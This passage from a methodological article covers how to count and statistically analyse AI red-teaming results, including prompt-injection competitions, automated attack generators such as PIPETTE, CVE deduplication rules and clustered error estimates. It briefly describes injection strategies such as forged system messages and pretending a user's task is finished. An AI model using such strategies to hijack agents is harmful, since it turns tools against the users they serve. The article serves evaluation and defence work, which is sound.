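The researchers saw that one person repeatedly trying a favourite strategy could distort its success rate. They wrote that "it's unclear what is the right way of deduplicating for such cases" and left the data as they were. This was sensible because counting the simulation template once would hide that it worked in 21 scenarios, although counting every use lets one person's persistence affect the rate.

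Evaluators can limit this effect without deciding which attacks are the same. Dziemian and colleagues included at most nine successful attacks in their benchmark for each pair of model and scenario, although all nine could be versions of one template. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted teams instead of emails. Their *team success rate* is the share of teams that solved a level, out of those that attempted it, so each team counts once however many emails it sends. On the levels where attackers had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of teams got past a text classifier protecting GPT-4o-mini, but only 17% got past all the defences together.

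### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Repeated strategies can cause practical problems when developers use successful attacks to train a model to resist them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported on *PIPETTE*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in which the larger of two collections of attacks often produced the weaker defence.

The researchers started with two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn from which of their attacks succeed. The researchers ran each program against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

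The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of correct behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, with three attack methods not used in training. Two could rewrite an attack about 250 times per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

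| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence that the larger collection was harmful. The gap between 19 and 11 is just under two standard errors if the tasks are independent, and the other gaps are one or two tasks. The test was also unusually hard because, according to Zorz, the researchers chose these 40 tasks after simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

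The results for PIPETTE are more convincing. It collected the most attacks against both models, including 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the best defence in every row. So a large collection does no harm in itself. He et al. think the important difference is the number of strategies a collection covers.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these work on the attacks' wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy a check of this kind by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Comparing embeddings of whole attacks doesn't solve this problem, because task details such as email addresses and account numbers affect the similarity too much. Two attacks can share almost no words and still use the same trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished.

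PIPETTE therefore compares explanations of the attacks instead of the attacks. A language model explains how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. PIPETTE turns these explanations into embeddings and searches for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. A language model then grades how fully the known strategies explain each new attack, and the researchers rescale the grade to run from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the attack uses no new strategy.

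The researchers also used this score to measure how well each program's collection explained a set of unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 of 250 training steps, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This is consistent with the two older programs repeating themselves. It doesn't prove that coverage caused the better defence, because the collections also differed in size and sampling method, and the scores depend on a language model's judgement.

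### Same cause and same repair

Two attacks that use the same strategy may exploit different weaknesses. A forged system message might work on one agent because the model treats text in that format as genuine, and on another because the software around the model removes the label that marks the message as outside text. To merge findings by cause, testers need to know what went wrong in the system.

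Software testers have long faced a similar problem with *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record the crashes. Testers can't investigate every crash, so they use shortcuts to guess which ones have the same cause. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) compared two of these shortcuts with the actual repairs to one program. The first treats crashes as different if the inputs took different paths through the code. It counted 57,142 different crashes, but nine repairs removed all of them. The second compares the functions that were running at the moment of the crash. It came closer but still counted too many, and sometimes merged crashes from different bugs. Later researchers built tests around known bugs. Magma, a benchmark from 2020, for example, puts them into real programs along with code that records when an input triggers each one.

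Security tools often rely on location. In GitLab's *Vulnerability deduplication process*, two findings are duplicates if they come from the same type of scan, have the same location and share at least one identifier, such as an entry number in a public list of flaws. The comparison ignores CWE numbers because many unrelated findings share the same one. GitLab merges findings cautiously, keeping both when two types of scan find the same listed flaw.

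Location helps show whether two findings are the same failure, but more for some types of flaw than for others. Losada, in *Engineering the Impossible*, explains how the security company XBOW handles this. One wrong setting can make every page of a website reveal its error details, and that is a single problem however many pages it affects. But if an attacker can insert code through two different fields on one page, each field may need its own repair. XBOW's system compares findings by description, steps to reproduce, location and impact, and weights these four parts differently for different types of flaw. It sets the weights by comparing how it groups findings with how human analysts group them.

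XBOW says the system reduced the number of reported findings by about 30% and removed about 90% of duplicates. If it removed nothing else, about a third of the original findings were duplicates. But Losada doesn't say how often the system merges flaws that are different, which is the more dangerous mistake. XBOW measured the 90% agreement with the analysts on the same data it used to set the weights, so the figure is probably higher than it would be on new data.

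The test that best suits a repair list comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign identifiers should consider whether flaws are *independently fixable*, meaning a developer could fix one without fixing the other. If one error occurs only when another does, the two count as one flaw. The rules give the example of a number that grows too large for its storage space and causes a program to write outside its memory area.

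The CVE Program used to rely more on the type of flaw when deciding how many identifiers to assign. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed basing the number on whether flaws can be fixed independently, and MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* put that test first. The change makes sense because two flaws of the same type may need separate fixes, and a single fix may remove flaws of different types.

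This test is harder to apply to AI models because retraining a model can change its behaviour everywhere, whereas a repair to ordinary software usually changes particular lines of code. Testers can start by changing one part of the system at a time, for instance by removing a tool or marking outside text more clearly, and noting which attacks stop working. Attacks that stop together may have the same cause. After the real repair, testers should rerun all the successful attacks to see which ones it stopped.

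When testers repair one failure and rerun other attacks to see whether they share its cause, some attacks may fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models that those attacks had originally beaten, many failed although nobody had repaired anything. An attack that works half the time has a one in 32 chance of failing five reruns in a row. A repair can also mislead testers by making the model less capable. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to 15%. A model that can barely do its job will resist many attacks even if they have no common cause, so testers should check that the system still does its ordinary work after a repair.

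Grouping by cause and grouping by repair can also give different counts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the simulation template worked on nine models because of a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. That would be one cause, but each model would need its own repair. Conversely, a developer who stops an agent from sending any email makes one repair that blocks attacks with many different causes.

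The CVE rules also exclude some things that AI testers normally count. Under these rules, getting past a defence that is imperfect by nature shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. So a prompt that gets past a safety filter might not receive a CVE identifier. This makes CVE's definition of a flaw less useful for AI red-teaming than its test for telling flaws apart.

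### Merging too much or too little

Suppose a tester in the example test wrongly merges one of the six single hits with templates A and B. The report then lists six failures instead of seven. The engineers repair the cause that A and B share, rerun a prompt from template A, find that it no longer works and close the case. The weakness behind the single hit remains in the system, and nobody is looking for it.

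If the tester makes the opposite mistake and lists A and B as separate failures, the report will list eight failures, and the engineers will lose some time before they notice that the repair for A also fixed B. For a repair list, this is usually the less harmful mistake, because the engineers will discover it as they work.

Recording the same flaw as separate entries does more harm when there are many of them. If one flaw appears hundreds of times, reviewers may never reach the rare and serious flaws. Inflated totals also make comparisons misleading. For example, a company that says it tested its agent against 7,000 successful attacks may have tested it against variations of a few dozen techniques.

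Whether to combine findings in doubtful cases depends on the purpose of the count. The National Vulnerability Database's simplified guide, *CNAs and CVE Counting*, allows bugs to be combined if it is unclear whether developers can fix them separately. That suits a public catalogue, where duplicate identifiers confuse users. But a red team that wants every weakness repaired should keep doubtful findings separate, especially if the possible harm is severe.

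Testers can reduce the harm from both mistakes by making merges reversible. They should keep every original finding, record which rule put it in its group, and, after a repair, rerun the whole group instead of one typical example. GitLab keeps the first finding in each set of duplicates and skips the rest. This is less risky with a scanner, which can run again, than with a human attacker, who may never try the same prompt again.

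In the example test, exact matching gives a count of 24 if all the prompts differ, a similarity rule that recovers the templates perfectly gives eight, and merging by diagnosis gives seven. A reader who sees all three counts can tell how much of the total comes from repetition.

### Credit for the people who find failures

Two people can both deserve credit for finding the same failure, so a rule for counting failures doesn't settle how to reward the finders. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually pay only the first person to report each flaw, so someone who finds it independently a day later gets nothing. This policy rewards speed and keeps costs down, but it also gives people a reason to send in half-finished reports, or to split one flaw into several reports to be paid more than once.

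Language models make this situation more common. In April 2026, Lang (2026), a member of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue during the embargo, when a flaw is kept secret while developers prepare a repair. Lang was replying to an argument that any flaw found with a language model should be treated as already public. The message gives no numbers. If many people can find a flaw by asking a model similar questions, though, the first-reporter rule mostly rewards whoever asked first. Later reports are still valuable to the developer because they show that attackers could probably find the flaw too, but a programme that pays nothing for them may stop receiving them.

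LLMail-Inject gave points to every team that solved a level. The first team started with 1 point, the second with 0.95, the third with 0.95², and so on down to a minimum of 0.75. The organisers then multiplied each team's points by 0.85ⁿ, where n was the number of teams that had solved the level, so each team's points for that level fell whenever another team solved it.

If only one team solved a level, it got 0.85 points. If 10 teams solved it, the first got 0.20 and the last 0.15. If 20 teams solved it, the first got only 0.04, and all 20 together got about 0.61, less than a sole solver got. The rule strongly rewarded solving difficult targets and gave only a small bonus for speed. It also gave teams a good reason to keep their methods secret.

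But the formula didn't reward new methods. A team could use one trick on many levels and collect points for each. One winning team reported that a structure that worked in one scenario usually worked on its other levels. Only the blocklist in the second phase forced participants to move away from earlier attacks.

Organisers could also split a fixed reward equally among everyone who finds the same flaw. That would be fairer to independent finders than paying only the first, but people can abuse it. If two people find a flaw and one reports it again under a false name, that person's share rises from a half to two thirds.

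Another approach is to score novelty directly. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 47 vulnerabilities that their program found in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and they describe 12 as novel. Experts rated each finding from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity makes up 40% of the total score and the other three 20% each. A finding rated 1 for novelty and 10 for everything else still scores 8.2 out of 10, so the score is better for deciding what to repair first than for discouraging repetition.

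PIPETTE has a stricter rule for its attack program. Besides the usual reward for success, the program gets a bonus of 1 minus a score for how much of the attack known strategies explain. A successful attack that they explain completely earns no bonus, and neither does a new idea that fails. An organiser could offer human testers a similar bonus but would need a good way to recognise new strategies. If it compared only the wording, testers could earn the bonus by rewording old attacks, much as RL-Hammer did by changing capital letters.

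## Repeated attempts and related prompts

Evaluators can leave repeats out of a list of failures but not out of a success rate. For a rate, they need to account for the overlap by stating how many attempts they made at each goal and using a wider margin of error when prompts are similar.

### One try or many

The *one-shot rate* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The *K-try rate* is the probability that at least one of K attempts at the same goal succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the K-try rate is

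1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A prompt that works once in 100 tries on average has a 1% chance of working on a single try. The chance that it works at least once is 39% in 50 tries and 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²) in 392 tries.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The comparison covered two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The first, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The second, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The developers of Generation Exploitation ran both attacks and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own and 0.31 for GCG.

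GCG got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got eight under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. GCG's 0.31 is therefore a success rate for one try and Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is close to a success rate for 392, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG's search went through for each goal.

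Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the plain prompts again, with 49 responses under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings. The 49-try rate rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a larger comparison, in which other researchers gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per goal and the plain prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain prompts 50 times at a very random setting, 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that counted as a success. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a new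 attack clearly needs to beat simple repetition to count as an improvement.

These models are old, and some of the 160 prompts weren't harmful, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous any model is. But the point about measurement applies to any model whose answers vary.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful and its mistakes are independent, a model that never misbehaves will have a 50-try rate of 39% and a 392-try rate of 98%. Before reporting a K-try rate, evaluators should have a person read the responses the judge counted as successes.

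### Why an average is not enough

The K-try rate for a set of goals depends on how success is spread over the goals, so evaluators can't work it out from the average one-shot rate alone. The table shows three sets of goals that all have an average one-shot rate of 1%.

| How success is spread | 1 try | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 39% | 98% |
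| The chance varies from goal to goal (beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9) | 1% | 17% | 31% |
| One goal in 100 always works and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row uses the approach of *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which gives each goal its own success probability and describes those probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The number of successful tries on a goal then follows a beta-binomial distribution. Testers can fit the curve to a few tries per goal and use it to predict the result of many, though the prediction gets less reliable the further it goes beyond the tries they made.

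The example test shows the same effect. If all 200 prompts had an independent 12% chance of success, 72% of the templates would have at least one hit in ten tries. Only eight of the 20 templates (40%) do, because two templates account for most of the hits. A tester could also report the 100% success rate of the best template, A, but would be choosing A because of its results. To measure A's success rate fairly, the tester would have to test new prompts written from it.

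The right rate depends on the attacker. The K-try rate applies to someone who can easily try again and can tell when an answer is useful. If an attacker plants one instruction in an email that an agent will read only once, their chance of success is closer to the one-shot rate.

Repeated tries can also make an estimate of the one-shot rate more precise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions is also random. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. Treating every answer as a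 separate observation would make the result look too precise.

### Prompts from one family

Prompts that share a template cause a similar problem. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends a method from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*, which lets results within a group agree and requires only that the groups are independent. For hits and misses it comes to

√(Σ(h − mp)²) / n,

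where n is the number of prompts, p is the overall success rate, and the sum runs over the families, each with m prompts and h hits. The quantity h − mp is how far a family's hits are from what the overall rate would predict. If hits and misses largely cancel out within each family, these gaps are small. If whole families succeed or fail together, they are large.

In the example test, the overall rate of 12% predicts 1.2 hits per template. Template A is 8.8 above that and B is 6.8 above. The six templates with one hit are each 0.2 below, and the 12 with none are each 1.2 below. The squares add up to

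77.44 + 46.24 + 0.24 + 17.28 = 141.2.

The square root is 11.9, and dividing by 200 gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats all 200 prompts as independent, gives 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.4% to 23.6%, instead of about 7.5% to 16.5%.

Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, a similar test.

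The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly results within a family agree. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between families. In the example test, after an adjustment for chance, the variance between templates is about 0.070 and the variance within them is about 0.039, so ρ is 0.070/0.109, or about 0.64. A value of 0 would mean that sharing a template made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that prompts from the same template always gave the same result.

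The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping increases the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Kish, who gave this approximation in 1965 for groups of m:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten prompts per template, that is 1 + 9 × 0.64, or about 6.8. Dividing 200 by 6.8 gives an *effective sample size* of about 29. The 200 prompts fix the success rate about as precisely as 29 unrelated prompts would. (The formula for a panel of judges works in the same way, with judges in place of prompts.)

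Writing more prompts from the same templates would hardly help. With 100 prompts from each of the 20 templates, the tester would have 2,000 results but an effective sample size of only 31. With 200 templates and one prompt from each, the effective sample size would be 200.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how the number of templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and by 2.7 points when they came from 100. Qiu also predicted the ratio between the two from a pilot on 15 other questions. The typical prediction was 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Red teams could make the same kind of prediction from an earlier test and use it to choose the number of templates before writing the prompts.

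### What the margin of error assumes

This kind of interval assumes that the average over families roughly follows a bell curve, which requires many families with none dominating. Here there are only twenty families, and two templates supply 18 of the 24 hits. The usual corrections for a small number of families give an interval from about −0.8% to 24.8%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

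Evaluators can avoid impossible values by resampling whole families, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw 20 templates at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculate the success rate, then do the same thing thousands of times. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, uses 10,000 such draws for some of its intervals. In the example test, the middle 95% of the results would run from about 2.5% to 25%. This range is still rough because about one draw in eight would contain neither A nor B.

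The clustered standard error also assumes that the 20 templates are a sample from all the templates testers might have written. If the developer only wants to know how often new prompts from these same 20 would succeed, the choice of templates no longer adds error, and the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, even lower than the ordinary formula gives. Reports should make clear whether the interval applies to these 20 templates or to all the templates testers might have written.

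Families should reflect how the testers chose the prompts, so a shared cause is not enough to put A and B in one family. If two people thought of A and B separately, the templates are two independent pieces of evidence about how often an attacker will come across that weakness. If somebody wrote B because A had worked, the two belong in one family, and grouping them raises the standard error from 5.9 to 8.1 points.

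Grouping can even improve precision when evaluators compare two systems on the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both systems, and subtracting one system's result from the other's on each prompt cancels out that shared difficulty. *Who Gets Named* therefore doesn't apply the design effect to its comparisons between models, because the correction would go in the wrong direction. If the prompts come in families, evaluators should still cluster the differences by family.

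### Correlations in recent data

Several recent studies measured how much their results were correlated. *Who Gets Named* sent 120 prompts to four models, five times each. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment. It measured the correlation on the 5,180 questions about choosing the most relevant action.

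| Data | Group | Results per group | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example test | template | 10 | 0.64 | 6.8 | 29 out of 200 |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 out of 2,400 |
| Zhang and Martinez | judged answer | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.3 | 1.07–1.81 out of 10 |
| De Silva and colleagues | rule | about 44 | 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 out of 5,180 |

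The figures from Zhang and Martinez at Google are for a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. They suggest that asking a judge several times does little to make it more reliable, because a judge that misreads a response will usually misread it again. The effective number of judgements can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgements, so the limit is 2 if ρ is 0.5 and about 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, going from ten judgements to 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. The models were fairly small and were checking answers to reasoning questions, so a judge of harmful responses may have a different correlation, but testers shouldn't assume it is low without measuring it.

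The last row of the table is probably too pessimistic. A correlation of 0.90 would mean that a model gets nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all of them wrong, but on average only about 19% of rules had accuracy of 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. De Silva and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals with the rule as the unit, which were 3.2 times as wide as those that treat each question as independent. That corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500, so the 5,180 questions still provide only about a tenth as much information as the same number of independent questions would.

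### When a few people make most of the attempts

One person's attempts can also form a family. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 50 people made about 88% of the attempts, yet the reported success rates have very narrow 95% intervals.

| Type of agent | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses software tools | 4.82% | 4.68%–4.96% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 3.13% | 2.96%–3.31% |
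| Writes code | 2.51% | 2.41%–2.62% |

Dziemian and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these intervals. Under the ordinary formula, intervals this narrow would require roughly 210,000 independent attempts in total. That is most of the competition's 271,588 attempts, so the intervals almost certainly don't account for repeat participants.

Even a weak correlation would matter here because the groups are so large. The 50 most active participants made nearly 4,800 attempts each on average. Because group sizes differ this much, the m in the design effect should be an average that gives larger groups more weight, which here is at least 4,200. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be about 43, and the margin of error on the overall success rate of 3.2% would grow from 0.07 to about 0.43 percentage points. The 0.01 is an illustration, and the real value could be higher or lower.

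The results are also grouped by scenario. The computer-use figure comes from only eight scenarios, so a different eight might have given quite a different rate, regardless of who the attackers were.

This doesn't overturn the competition's main result. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the gap between 0.5% for the strongest model and 8.5% for the weakest is probably too large for a few prolific participants to explain. Differences between closely ranked models are much less certain. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and they recommend running each attack several times and resampling the results in future.

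### A campaign is one trial

Participants in a competition learn from each response, so their later attempts depend on their earlier ones. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer, has run one trial rather than 100.

An expert's 100 prompts count as one trial because they succeed or fail for shared reasons. If the expert starts with a bad idea, all 100 may fail because of it. If the expert finds a promising approach at the 30th prompt, the remaining 70 have a better chance than the first 30. To get a second trial, somebody has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and no access to what happened the first time. If two of five such campaigns succeed, the success rate is two out of five, however many prompts they used.

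A campaign counted as one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break the system, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. Now suppose an unsafe system would fail on 0.1% of fixed prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. Getting no hits from 520 of those prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely with the acceptable system.

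Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate how much depends on the campaign's quality. If a campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of system, its failure to break one doesn't help testers tell which kind it is. Testers therefore need to try their methods on a system with a known weakness, and ideally on an acceptable one as well. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may benefit from an argument for skilled attacks over fixed lists of prompts, but the calculations are easy to check.

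Testers also have to use the same unit in the numerator and denominator. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It reports four cases, among 328 prompts, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses, which is needed to calculate a rate per response.

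If a prompt counted as a failure when any of its five responses was bad, there were between four and 20 bad responses, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. A developer needs the rate per response to predict how often users will see a bad answer. In a preliminary look at nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact total, and none with information on how the responses were correlated.

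### What zero hits prove

The success rate can be above zero even when a test has no hits. If the success rate is p, the chance of no hits in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts, the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of no hits would have been less than 5%.

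This limit is weaker than it may sound. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing. Kaur calculates that it would take about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

The limit of 0.57% is correct only if the attempts are independent. If the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, the limit depends on how strongly results for prompts from the same template are correlated.

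| Correlation within templates | 95% upper limit after no hits in 520 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% |
| 0.64, as in the example test | 2.5% |
| 1 (prompts from one template always agree) | 5.6% |

The middle two rows use the beta-binomial distribution, in which each template has its own success probability. With a correlation of 0.64, this distribution gives 2.5%, while the shortcut of dividing 520 by the design effect and applying the rule of three to the result gives 3.9%. Kaur warns against the shortcut because the design effect describes variance and an effective sample size isn't a real number of trials.

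Testers can't tell from a test with no hits which row applies. If every prompt fails, the results are identical both within and between templates, so the data contain no information about ρ. Testers have to take a value from an earlier test that produced hits or choose a cautiously high one.

The upper limit also applies only to the kind of prompts that the testers used. For example, five hundred failed attempts in English don't establish an upper limit for attempts in Welsh.

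### Choosing the weights

An average over attempts also depends on how much weight each one gets. Weighting every prompt equally is appropriate when the prompts are a fair sample of the attempts that matter, such as a random selection from a system's logs, because types of attack that are common in reality then appear more often in the test.

If the number of prompts in a family reflects only how long the testers spent on it, giving each family equal weight is better. In the example test, both methods give the same rate because every template has ten prompts. If template A had 50 successful prompts instead of ten, the rate by prompt would rise to 27%, but the average of the 20 template rates would stay at 12%.

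Weighting by family depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a family. If a tester splits one successful template into three families, its weight triples, so evaluators should define the families before they see the results.

The choice can change a ranking. In the DiagnosticIQ benchmark, one type of equipment, air handling units, accounts for 58% of the questions. On the 5,180 questions described above, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 76.6% and GPT-5.4 scores 75.3% when every question counts equally. When every type of equipment counts equally, GPT-5.4 leads 72.1% to 70.8%. De Silva and colleagues kept the imbalance because air handling units are the most common equipment in practice, but recommend a balanced score as the official one.

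A developer who wants to predict the number of incidents should weight by expected use. Suppose that 1% of real attack attempts resemble template A, 1% resemble B and 10% resemble the six minor templates, while the rest resemble the 12 that never worked. The expected success rate is then

0.01 × 100% + 0.01 × 80% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.8%.

This rate is far below 12%, but it can change quickly. If template A spreads online until it makes up 40% of attempts, and the others shrink in proportion, the rate rises to 41% without any change in the model. Attackers choose what works, so a rate based on past use will tend to be too low once an effective attack becomes public. The new figure would also depend almost entirely on ten prompts from a single template, so it would be much less precise than you would expect from a test of 200 prompts.

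Data on real attacks are also scarce. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from ordinary chatbot users and found that the harmful prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The sets therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Without such data, evaluators can report the hits and attempts for each family, so that developers can recalculate the rate if they learn what attackers actually send.

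## Overlapping windows and scan statistics

Developers who test a system over several months often want to know whether hits were unusually frequent at some point, because a sudden rise may mean that an update weakened a safeguard. They usually check by counting the hits in each time window. If the windows overlap, the same hits can be counted more than once and set off more than one alarm.

Suppose a monitor starts a new seven-day window every day and raises an alarm for each window with at least four hits. Testers get four hits that month, split between days 10 and 11. The six windows that start on days 5 to 10 all cover both days, so the monitor raises six alarms. Someone who reads only the list of alarms could mistake this one burst for six.

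Rolling reports cause a similar problem. Suppose testers make 100 attempts a week and normally get two hits, but one week they get ten. A developer who publishes a four-week success rate every week will report 4% instead of 2% four times in a row. The fifth report will return to 2% because the bad week has dropped out of the average, even if nobody has repaired anything.

Each of these reports shares three of its four weeks with the one before. *Scan Statistic Tail Probability Assessment Based on Process Covariance and Window Size* (Reiner-Benaim, 2013) gives a formula for the covariance of two overlapping sums. If the weekly counts are independent, it reduces to σ²(w − g), where σ² is the variance of one week's count, w is the number of weeks in each sum and g is the number of weeks between their starts. For consecutive reports, dividing by the variance of one sum, σ²w, gives a correlation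 of (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. A year of data produces 49 rolling reports but only 13 separate four-week periods, so three high reports in a row are much weaker evidence of a lasting problem than three high periods that don't overlap.

### The largest count in any window

The *scan statistic* is the largest number of hits in any window of a given length as the window slides over the record. Because it is a single number, a burst that falls in six overlapping windows isn't counted six times. The analyst then needs to know how large that number would get by chance.

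In his 1963 thesis, Joseph Naus asked how likely it is, when N points fall at random on a line, that some interval of a given length contains at least k of them. He began working on this question in 1961, as a Harvard graduate student who also worked for a research group with a US Navy contract, according to Wallenstein in *Scan Statistics: Methods and Applications* (2009, edited by Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein). The Navy probably wanted to know about ships gathering in one part of the ocean. The name "scan statistic" appeared about 15 years after the thesis. Cressie (1980), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Scan Statistic Under Uniformity*, credits Naus with showing that the generalised likelihood ratio, a standard method for constructing tests, also leads to this statistic.

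If a 100-day test produces eight hits at random times, the probability of finding a seven-day window that contains at least four of them depends on which windows the analyst checks.

| Windows checked | Probability of at least four hits in one of them |
|---|---|
| One week named in advance | 0.13% |
| 14 separate weeks | 1.9% |
| Every seven-day window, whenever it starts | 6.3% |
| 94 windows, one starting each day (Bonferroni) | at most 12.6% |

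The first figure applies only if the analyst had a reason, such as a planned update, to name that week before seeing any hits. The second applies to a calendar of fixed weeks, which can miss a burst. For example, two hits at the end of one week and two at the start of the next would leave both weeks below four. Rabinowitz similarly notes that disease clusters are unlikely to follow the boundaries of arbitrary units.

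The last row uses the Bonferroni bound, which adds up the chance of a false alarm in each window: 94 × 0.134% = 12.6%. This upper limit is valid but very loose here. The 94 daily windows are among the possible sliding windows, so the true probability of a false alarm in at least one daily window can't be higher than the probability for all sliding windows, which is about half the bound.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

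Wallenstein and Neff (1987), in *An approximation for the distribution of the scan statistic*, provide a formula that is easy to calculate by hand. Let w be the length of the window as a share of the whole period, which here is 7/100 = 0.07. For a window fixed in advance, each of the N hits has a probability w of falling inside it, so the number inside follows a binomial distribution. Let b(k; N, w) be the probability of exactly k hits inside and G(k; N, w) the probability of at least k. The probability that some sliding window contains at least k hits is then about

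(k/w − N − 1) b(k; N, w) + 2G(k; N, w).

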